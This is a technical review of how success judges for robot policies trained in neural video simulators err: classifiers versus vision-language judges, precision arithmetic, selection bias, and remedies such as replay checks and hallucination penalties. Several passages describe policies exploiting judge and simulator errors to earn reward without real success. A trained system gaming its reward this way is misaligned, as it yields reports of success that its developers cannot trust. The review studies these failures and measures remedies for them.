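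### RAW-Dream: three judges in the same simulators

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, compare a narrow classifier with general judges by training the same policy on each one's verdicts. Their method, RAW-Dream, uses a neural simulator trained on 90 LIBERO tasks. They test it on four other LIBERO sets of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). The policy first learns from one demonstration per task, which gives it an average success rate of 43.4%.

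The three judges differ in what they have learned:

- **The classifier** is a VideoMAE model like WMPO's. For each task set, it learns from the same ten demonstrations as the policy. The ends of demonstrations are positives, and early segments and segments from other tasks are negatives.
- **Qwen3-VL** gets no training for the tasks. It receives four frames a second and answers five times, and a rollout needs at least four votes for success.
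- **Robometer**, from *Robometer* (2026), is a smaller Qwen3-VL model fine-tuned on a large robot dataset that includes LIBERO. The researchers use it as a reference for what a judge with plenty of relevant data can do.

The zero-shot version of the neural simulator was trained without any data from the four task sets. The co-trained version's training data also included the ten demonstrations. LIBERO's own checker measured the trained policy's success over 500 attempts per task set. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

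| Judge | Zero-shot simulator | Co-trained simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations | −11.7 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | +6.0 | +11.1 |
| Robometer | +7.2 | +9.8 |

Qwen3-VL and Robometer perform too similarly to rank, but the classifier is clearly worse than both. It lowered the policy's success rate in seven of the eight combinations of simulator and task set, and raised it by only 0.6 points in the eighth.

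Wang and colleagues explain that the classifier overfitted to the look of expert demonstrations, so it misjudged the simulator's varied and often imperfect videos. They conclude that when task data is scarce, a general model's visual common sense is far more reliable than a trained classifier.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that generated frames caused the classifier to fail. The classifier was trained on only ten demonstrations, all successful, so it had never seen a near miss. WMPO's classifier learned from at least 128 of the policy's own attempts, including failures. The researchers left the ten-demonstration classifier out of a separate test on LIBERO's own video, partly because its results were "too low", so it apparently judged poorly even on frames without generation artifacts.

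The decision rule may have worsened the classifier's results. At the original threshold of 0.9, the classifier passed almost no generated rollouts, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5. Since one passing window was enough for success, the lower threshold could have counted many failures as successes. The rule alone doesn't explain the result, though, because Robometer also stopped at the first passing segment, with a threshold of 0.85, and did well.

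Some evidence suggests that poor frames hurt the classifier in particular. On Object, where the zero-shot simulator's video was by far the worst, the policy lost 23.2 points with the classifier in that simulator, but only 0.6 points in the co-trained one. Averaged over all four task sets, switching to the co-trained simulator improved the classifier's result by 8.3 points, compared with 5.1 for Qwen3-VL and 2.6 for Robometer. But the co-trained simulator and the classifier learned from the same ten demonstrations, so the simulator's video may have been unusually similar to the classifier's training data.

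### Accuracy on LIBERO's video and gains in training

In the separate test, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL and Robometer about 10,000 engine-rendered attempts from each task set. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded. The table shows one task set on which both judges did well and one on which both did badly.

| Task set | Qwen3-VL precision | Qwen3-VL recall | Robometer precision | Robometer recall |
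|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Goal | 61.1% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |

The policies did not improve in the same pattern. On Object in the zero-shot simulator, training with Qwen3-VL changed success by −0.4 points and training with Robometer by +3.6, because accurate judging could not make up for bad video. On Goal, Robometer accepted only 9% of the rendered successes, yet the policy trained with it in the zero-shot simulator gained 9.6 points. Robometer may have judged the generated Goal videos better than the rendered ones, or the gain may be due to chance, since it was only 1.0 point in the co-trained simulator. Either way, a policy's improvement is a poor measure of its judge's accuracy.

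Wang and colleagues also found that a short prompt worked better than longer prompts with step-by-step reasoning and robot-specific criteria, which made Qwen3-VL too strict. In their physical-robot experiments, which used the short prompt, training in the neural simulator raised success from 60 to 86 of 120 trials across four tasks.

### Replaying the same actions with new noise

RAW-Dream also checks for false successes without needing a better judge. The check relies on the random noise in video generation, which can produce different videos from the same actions.

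1. The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting frame, and Qwen3-VL judges each video.
2. For every attempt judged a success, the simulator replays the same actions with new noise.
3. Qwen3-VL judges the second video. If it now reports a failure, the attempt has no influence on training.
4. If more than two of the eight attempts fail this check, the training algorithm drops the whole group.

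The check raised average success by 2.9 points in the zero-shot simulator and 2.6 in the co-trained one. It helped most on Long (5.0 and 5.8 points), where errors have the most time to build up. The replays make video generation take about 1.3 times as long. After the first ten training steps in the zero-shot simulator, policies trained with the check were still no better on average than those trained without it.

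The check can catch only mistakes that vary with the noise. Suppose the simulator draws a certain failure as a success 20% of the time. If the two runs are independent, both will show a success only 4% of the time. At 90%, both will show a success 81% of the time. The second case may be common, because *Clean Forcing* found that most drift recurs across random seeds.

A disagreement could also come from the judge. Qwen3-VL's answers are partly random, so it might change its verdict on an identical video. Judging the first video twice would show how often that happens. Running the rejected action sequences in LIBERO would show how many really fail. Wang and colleagues illustrate three rejected rollouts but don't report either measurement.

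### World-Env: a prompted judge and a trained head

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *World-Env* that a trained judge worked better than a prompted one. Both judges use LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The prompted judge is LLaVA with a prompt asking whether the video shows the task being completed. The trained judge keeps LLaVA unchanged but adds a reward head, a small network that turns LLaVA's internal representation of the video into a probability of success. They trained the head on LIBERO demonstrations and the policy's own attempts in LIBERO, with a success label for every frame.

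The researchers trained a policy with each judge in two versions of their neural simulator. The table gives the policy's success rate in LIBERO, averaged over the same four task sets.

| The simulator's training data | Prompted LLaVA | LLaVA with reward head |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 71.2% | 79.6% |

The choice of judge hardly mattered with the poorer simulator, but the trained reward head added more than eight points with the better one. Both judges have the same broad pretraining, so that can't explain the gain.

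The trained head's advantage over the prompted judge may not come entirely from more accurate verdicts. The prompted judge answers yes or no, while the head gives a score between 0 and 1, so the policy can still learn from a group of attempts that would all get the same yes or no. The head also ends a rollout as soon as its score passes 0.5, which keeps the robot from disturbing a finished task. Xiao and colleagues report that the original policy succeeded 74.9% of the time in their main comparison but only 63.1% when it had to continue to the time limit. Their full method reached 79.6% in the main comparison. If the prompted judge's 71.2% was measured under the same conditions, training with that judge made the policy worse than the original.

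At a threshold of 0.5, the head has an accuracy of 0.925, a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.928. These figures and those for the other thresholds are consistent with a test set of 40 videos, with 14 successes and 26 failures. If that was the test set, the head accepted two of the 26 failures, a false-positive rate of 8% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 24%). The researchers don't say whether the videos were generated, and they give no equivalent figures for the prompted judge.

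They also added random noise to the simulator's output or changed its colours. The policy's success rate on Spatial fell from 87.6% to 85.4% with noise and to 87.0% with colour changes. These drops are small enough to be due to chance, and neither alteration resembles a vanishing object or a false grasp.

### World-VLA-Loop: a head trained with the simulator

In Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, the judge is part of the neural simulator. A small reward head predicts success from the simulator's compressed code for each new block of video. The head and the simulator learn together from successful attempts and near misses, with this training loss:

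L = L_video + λ Σ (r̂ₜ − rₜ)²

L_video measures errors in the video prediction, r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t, rₜ is the true reward, and λ weights the reward errors. A score above 0.9 counts as success.

This judge is trained on the simulator's own codes, so it doesn't have to generalize from camera footage to generated frames. Across eight tasks with 50 samples each, its verdicts matched the true outcomes 87.25% of the time, and the outcomes visible in the final generated frames matched them 88.5% of the time.

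For three of the tasks, Liu and colleagues also gave the generated frames to Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows how often each source matched the true outcome.

| Task | Outcome visible in the video | Reward head | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, first task | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| LIBERO-Object, second task | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| Real robot, cup on plate | 90% | 94% | 84% |

Most of Qwen3-VL's disadvantage comes from the second task. On the other two tasks, it matched two and five fewer videos than the head, and these gaps could be due to chance.

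On the second task, the visible outcome differed from the real outcome in 10% of videos, and Qwen3-VL's verdict differed from the real outcome in 42%. If both figures cover the same videos, Qwen3-VL misread the visible outcome in at least 32% of them and at most 52%. This assumes that the visible outcome is what a careful person would report. Liu and colleagues describe judging it from the final frames, apparently by eye.

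Learning to predict success also appears to help the simulator draw the right outcome. Without the success-prediction head, the outcome visible in the video matched reality for only 68%, 70% and 80% of samples on the three tasks. However, the judge and the simulator may make the same mistakes. In the first round of training on a real robot, the policy learned to move in front of a cube instead of pushing it properly, because the simulator didn't model that movement well. Adding the policy's new attempts to the training data corrected this in the next round.

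As in RAW-Dream, differences in the judges' accuracy did not closely match differences in policy success. On the second LIBERO-Object task, training raised success from 73.9% to 91.9% with the head and to 88.0% with a Qwen vision-language judge. That 3.9-point difference is much smaller than the 32-point gap in the accuracy test (90% versus 58%).

### Does broad pretraining protect a judge from generated frames?

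The comparisons support the narrower claim that a general model is a better choice than a classifier trained on almost no data. RAW-Dream shows this clearly, but its classifier was narrowly trained as well as short of data.

The vision-language judge's advantage seems to disappear with more data. *WoVR* (2026) compared a small image network that gives yes-or-no rewards with a Qwen3-VL-based model that gives graded ones. The small network was much faster and performed about as well. The project used 2,500 attempts per LIBERO task set, so its classifier probably had far more training data than RAW-Dream's. This is only a rough counterexample, because the two models also give different kinds of reward.

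Pretraining and task-specific training can also work together, as in Robometer and World-Env's judge, which both start from a general vision-language model and then learn from robot data. In *Robometer*, the model ranked six generated futures before each block of movements, and a robot's success rate in one cluttered scene rose from 20% to 70%. But fine-tuning has risks. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter judge beat larger general models on its own benchmark, but *FailBench* found the judge weaker than general models across other sources. *VLAW* found that its judge's direct answers were still too optimistic after fine-tuning.

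Broad pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a model will judge generated video accurately. In RAW-Dream's test, Qwen3-VL-8B had precision and recall above 90% on original LIBERO-Object video. In World-VLA-Loop, a model of the same size matched the true outcome for 84% and 58% of generated videos from two LIBERO-Object tasks. The generated frames may explain the lower scores, but World-VLA-Loop also used different prompts and included many near misses, which are hard to judge in any video.

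For a direct test, researchers could train a small classifier and fine-tune a vision-language model on the same sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled attempts, giving both models the same frames and the same rule for success. They would then compare the models' accuracy on LIBERO's video and on generated video of the same actions, using only pairs in which people see the same outcome. If broad pretraining helps a judge handle generated video, the vision-language model should lose less accuracy there than the classifier does, even when both have plenty of training data.

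## What wrong verdicts do to rankings, selection and training

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on how its verdicts are used. A team that compares policies averages hundreds of verdicts, and the resulting ranking can be correct even if many of the verdicts are wrong. The same error rates can do much more harm when a team selects individual rollouts or trains on them, because it then relies on each verdict separately.

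### Why a poor judge can rank policies well

Suppose a policy really succeeds in a share s of its attempts. Let TPR, the true-positive rate or recall, be the share of real successes that pass, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of real failures that pass. Both include the simulator's errors. The measured success rate is

m = s · TPR + (1 − s) · FPR = FPR + s · (TPR − FPR)

If a judge has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time scores 22%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 46%. The second score is 14 points too low, but the order is right. As long as TPR is higher than FPR, measured success rises linearly with true success. Given enough rollouts, these verdicts would rank policies correctly, and measured and true success would correlate perfectly. This helps explain how Tseng and colleagues got correlations of 0.79 to 0.88 from a judge that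 often disagreed with people.

The errors still increase the number of rollouts needed to compare policies. In this example, they shrink the measured gap between any two policies by 40%. To separate two policies that succeed 50% and 60% of the time by two standard errors, a team would need about 200 rollouts of each with perfect verdicts and about 540 with these error rates.

If the team knows the error rates, it can also recover the true success rate:

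s = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Here it corrects the score of 46% back to 60%.

All of this assumes that the error rates are the same for every policy. If the weaker policy's failures pass as successes 40% of the time instead of 10%, it scores 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46%, the same as the better policy. Any higher FPR would reverse the ranking. The correction doesn't fix this, because using an FPR of 10% for the weaker policy gives it a success rate of 60%, three times the true rate.

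Error rates probably differ between policies because policies fail in different ways. Few judges would report success if a robot arm never reaches the cup, but if the gripper closes just beside it, the simulator may wrongly draw a grasp. This could be why the first version of the WorldGym study gave OpenVLA about the same score with and without noise.

### RoboWorld's match with a real leaderboard

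Jeon and colleagues got a much better result with RoboWorld in July 2026. They took starting images from RoboArena's real-robot trials and ran eight openly released policies from them in a neural simulator, producing 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each, about 520 per policy. GPT-4o received one frame per second from each rollout, in two batches of 15 frames. It scored each batch from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted.

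The table compares the policies' average results with their scores on RoboArena's leaderboard.

| Scoring method | Judge | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| 0 to 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | not reported |
| Success or failure | GPT-4o | 0.901 | 0.922 |
| Success or failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.876 | not reported |
| 0 to 5, wrist camera also counts towards success | GPT-4o | not reported | 0.862 |

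Eight policies are too few to measure these correlations precisely. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.94 to 1.00 for the correlation of 0.989 and 0.54 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.901. One swap between neighbouring policies plus one tie would give a rank correlation of 0.970, and two more such swaps would lower it to 0.922.

The drop with success-or-failure scoring is still plausible, and it fits Jeon and colleagues' argument for giving partial credit when the simulator breaks down. But RoboArena's human evaluators also give credit for partial progress, so a graded score may simply be closer to what the leaderboard measures.

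GPT-4o was too lenient. It scored about 100 rollouts about one point higher on average than people did, and it sometimes scored rollouts as successes or near successes when the scene had hardly changed. Keeping the higher of two scores makes this worse. If GPT-4o wrongly passed 10% of failed batches and its errors were independent, 19% of failed rollouts would pass.

Adding the same amount to every policy's score doesn't change a correlation, so a lenient judge can still produce a correlation of 0.989. Jeon and colleagues don't break down the comparison with people by policy. The high correlation suggests that the judge was fairly evenly lenient across these eight policies, but it could still score a new policy with unusual failures far too high.

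They also edited some starting images to show places such as a spacecraft interior, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. Over 746 of these starting conditions, the correlation with the ordinary leaderboard was still 0.970, so the ranking was stable when the surroundings changed. However, nobody has tested the policies in such places, so these scores can't be checked against real results.

### Following actions and looking realistic

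Error rates can be similar across policies only if the simulator follows each policy's actions, including the bad ones. *GigaWorld-1* (July 2026) concludes that following actions over long rollouts matters more for evaluation than short-term realism. The study covers seven video models and four ways of feeding in the robot's actions. Its 324,000 "rollouts" are short segments sampled from more than 100 teams' competition entries. Each episode has 20 to 30 segments, so they make up roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete attempts.

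Annotators compared each attempt with a real one and scored it from 0 to 3. A video with the right outcome but poor visuals gets 2, and a good-looking video with the wrong outcome gets 1. The scale ranks outcome above appearance, so part of the conclusion is true by definition.

The study also tested which automatic video measures predict the human scores. According to *GigaWorld-1 / WMBench* (2026), a blog review of the paper, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.88 for consistency of the main objects and −0.45 for consistency of the background. The review's explanation for the negative correlation is that a model can keep the background steady by generating almost no movement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's consistency measures penalize nearly static video.

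*GigaWorld-1* aims for a high correlation between policies' success rates in the simulator and on real robots, but the review found no such correlation reported in its results. The study is therefore evidence about which simulators show the right outcome in a given attempt. It is reasonable to expect those simulators to rank policies better too, but this is an inference.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that generated video can look good and still be wrong. People labelled 50 short generated clips of LIBERO tasks and marked 18 as hallucinated. The researchers then tested whether low scores on a standard measure of image quality could identify those 18. The AUROC was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.48), where 0.5 is chance. In 69% of pairs of one hallucinated and one non-hallucinated clip, the hallucinated clip had the better image quality. Selecting only the clips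 with the best image quality would therefore have kept more hallucinations than selecting at random.

### How often a verdict of success is right

Precision, the share of success verdicts that are right, depends on how often the policy succeeds:

precision = s · TPR / m

The table uses a TPR of 0.7 throughout.

| True success rate | FPR | Measured success rate | Success verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
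| 60% | 0.1 | 46% | 91% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 22% | 64% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 46% | 30% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 13% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 11% | 7% |

If a detector passes 70% of successes and 10% of failures, and 5% of attempts truly succeed, then in 1,000 attempts it passes 35 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. Only 35 of its 130 success verdicts are right, even though its balanced accuracy is 0.8, slightly better than that of the best detector in *FailBench*. For 90% of the success verdicts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%.

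A success rate gives little information about whether individual verdicts are right. The two policies both score 46%, but nine out of ten success verdicts are right for one policy and three out of ten for the other.

A stricter cut-off helps, but perhaps not enough. With the error rates that *VLAW* measured on 40 trajectories, raising the cut-off would increase precision from 7% to 18% for a policy that succeeds 5% of the time.

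### Picking the highest-scoring candidate

Some teams score several possible actions and keep the one with the highest score. This tends to select overestimated actions, because a high score can reflect either a good action or an error that raised its score. If true quality and scoring error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, error accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over the mean score.

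Kong and colleagues measured the effect in *Trusting Imagined Futures* (November 2026). For each starting state in LIBERO, they had an original action sequence and four alternatives generated by OpenVLA. Each sequence lasted at most eight commands, or 0.4 seconds. A neural simulator generated a video of each sequence, and a reward model predicted the sequence's utility from 0 to 1. They found the true utility by running the same actions in LIBERO. Utility combines progress, handling of the right object, quality of manipulation, smoothness and safety, so low utility doesn't necessarily mean the task failed.

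An alternative scored highest in 310 of the 384 test states. In 219 of those 310 (71%), it was worse than the original.

The reward model was trained on generated videos, each paired with the result of the same actions in LIBERO, so its mistakes can't come from a lack of experience with generated frames. Kong and colleagues also trained reward models on the same task with different inputs, which shows how much the video contributes.

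| Input to the reward model | Picked the best of five | Mean true utility of picks | Picks worse than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image, instruction and actions | 29.95% | 0.4527 | 233 |
| The same plus generated video | 33.07% | 0.4603 | 219 |
| The same plus video of the actual execution | 50.52% | 0.4735 | 165 |

Random picks would find the best candidate about 20% of the time. Generated video improved on the first image and the actions by only 12 correct picks out of 384, which could be chance. Video of the execution improved on them by 79. (Kong and colleagues call this video recorded, but it comes from LIBERO, so its frames are engine-rendered.)

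Since each model trained on the kind of video it judged, the 17-point gap between the last two rows probably reflects errors or omissions in the generated videos. Even with the correct video, the model missed the best candidate about half the time. Some of those misses may not come from misreading the video, because 0.4-second candidates can be nearly equal and the utility includes contact problems that the camera may not show.

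Selecting actions by an unreliable score raised average utility from 0.4444 with the original actions to 0.4603, even though most replacements were worse. The average improvement must therefore have been more than 2.4 times as large as the average loss.

Kong and colleagues then trained a small network, the auditor, to recognize candidates whose predicted utility was much too high. Its inputs are the reward model's predictions and uncertainty, and simple measurements of the video such as sharpness and movement. A candidate now replaces the original only if its predicted lead is above 0.15 and the auditor rates the risk as low.

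| Selection rule | Replacements in 384 states | Worse than the original | Policy success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | 0 | 73.25% |
| Highest score | 310 | 219 | 74.23% |
| Highest score with a lead above 0.15 | 186 | 121 | 74.78% |
| The same plus the auditor | 111 | 59 | 76.25% |

The last column gives average success in LIBERO over three training runs. Using the auditor raised average success by 1.5 points over the lead requirement alone, and the gain appeared in all three runs. But even with the auditor, slightly more than half of the replacements were worse than the original.

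Bad picks did limited damage in this study because the generated videos influenced only which actions were chosen, and the policy learned from what happened when those actions ran in LIBERO. A policy that trains inside the neural simulator learns from generated frames and from rewards based on them, so nothing corrects a false success.

### When training rewards failures

When real successes are rare, false positives can strongly influence reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy trained by Sharma and colleagues' method never succeeds, and the judge independently passes each failed attempt with 10% probability. With eight attempts per group, 57% of groups contain at least one false positive, and the policy learns only from those groups. If only one attempt in a group passes, it gets a weight of about +2.5, twice what each passing attempt would get if three passed.

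Random false positives push the policy in different directions and partly cancel out. Regularly passing a particular kind of failure is worse, because training then makes that failure more common. The false-positive rate then rises as the policy changes, even though the judge stays the same. A judge that was good enough to rank a team's initial policies may therefore be unsafe as a reward for improving them.

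*From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports training a policy on a nut-assembly task with Qwen3-VL's verdicts as the only reward. The judged reward rose during training, but the policy's true success stayed at zero. The task ran in MetaWorld, so the frames were engine-rendered rather than generated, and the judge's errors in reading them were enough on their own to cause the problem.

The paper's remedy is to tune the wording of the instruction before training. A second vision-language model rewrites the instruction, and the procedure keeps a new version only if it lowers an error score on a few demonstrations. The score counts false positives far more heavily than missed successes. On a can-moving task, this cut the false-positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but it also cut the share of successes accepted from 100% to 68.8%. These figures are optimistic because they come from the same three demonstrations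 used for tuning. The negative examples were also all early parts of successful attempts, so none showed a failed ending.

Policies learned better with the tuned instructions, both in conventional simulators and on a physical robot that puts a lid on a pot. On the robot, success was about 20% higher after 100 episodes than with the original instruction. But some of the tuned wording is odd. One instruction calls a blue stick red, apparently because that suits how the model represents the image. An instruction fitted this closely to one kind of frame may work less well on generated frames, and the paper warns of overfitting if visual conditions change.

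### What WoVR and HaWMPO measured

In a neural simulator, a policy can exploit the simulator's errors as well as the judge's. In *WoVR* (February 2026), success during training keeps rising in the neural simulator, where a small reward classifier gives the verdicts, while success in LIBERO lags behind. The gap narrows after the simulator is retrained on new attempts by the improved policy.

The next table gives the final success rate in LIBERO, averaged over the Spatial and Object task sets.

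| Attempts used to train the simulator | Where rollouts start | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 by the original policy | some near critical moments | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the original policy | some near critical moments | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | some near critical moments | 82.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | always at the beginning | 79.7% |

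An extra 1,000 attempts from the original policy added 1.7 points, while the same number from the improved policy added 6.7. The simulator evidently needs examples of the policy's current behavior, not just more data. Starting some rollouts shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail added 2.8 points, probably because the simulator has less time to drift before the decisive contact.

These results fit the idea that policies exploit hallucinations, but they don't measure how often this happens. The gap could also grow because the simulator becomes less accurate on unfamiliar actions, even if the policy doesn't favour the simulator's errors. Researchers could distinguish the two by taking accepted rollouts from several points in training and replaying their actions in LIBERO. If the policy is exploiting errors, the same kinds of false success should become more frequent.

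*HaWMPO* keeps the simulator fixed and reduces the reward for clips that look unreliable:

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

H is a hallucination score from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A trained network predicts H from the generated frames and the robot's actions. Its AUROC was 0.94 on the 50 clips that people labelled. With α at 0.3, the penalty removes at most 30% of the reward, so a false success still gets a much higher reward than a visible failure.

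Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty after 200 steps.

| LIBERO task set | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Most of the average gain comes from Spatial. If each figure comes from 500 attempts, which would be consistent with the rounding, the differences on Object and Goal could easily be due to chance. A stronger penalty, with α at 1, raised Goal to 66.2%, but the researchers found that setting by trying several values on the same tasks. They don't report how many false successes the policy was rewarded for with or without the penalty, so the gain on Spatial is only indirect evidence that the penalty prevents exploitation.

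On a physical robot, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for a policy trained by WoVR's method and 27 for the original policy. The three-trial difference between the two training methods is too small to show which is better.
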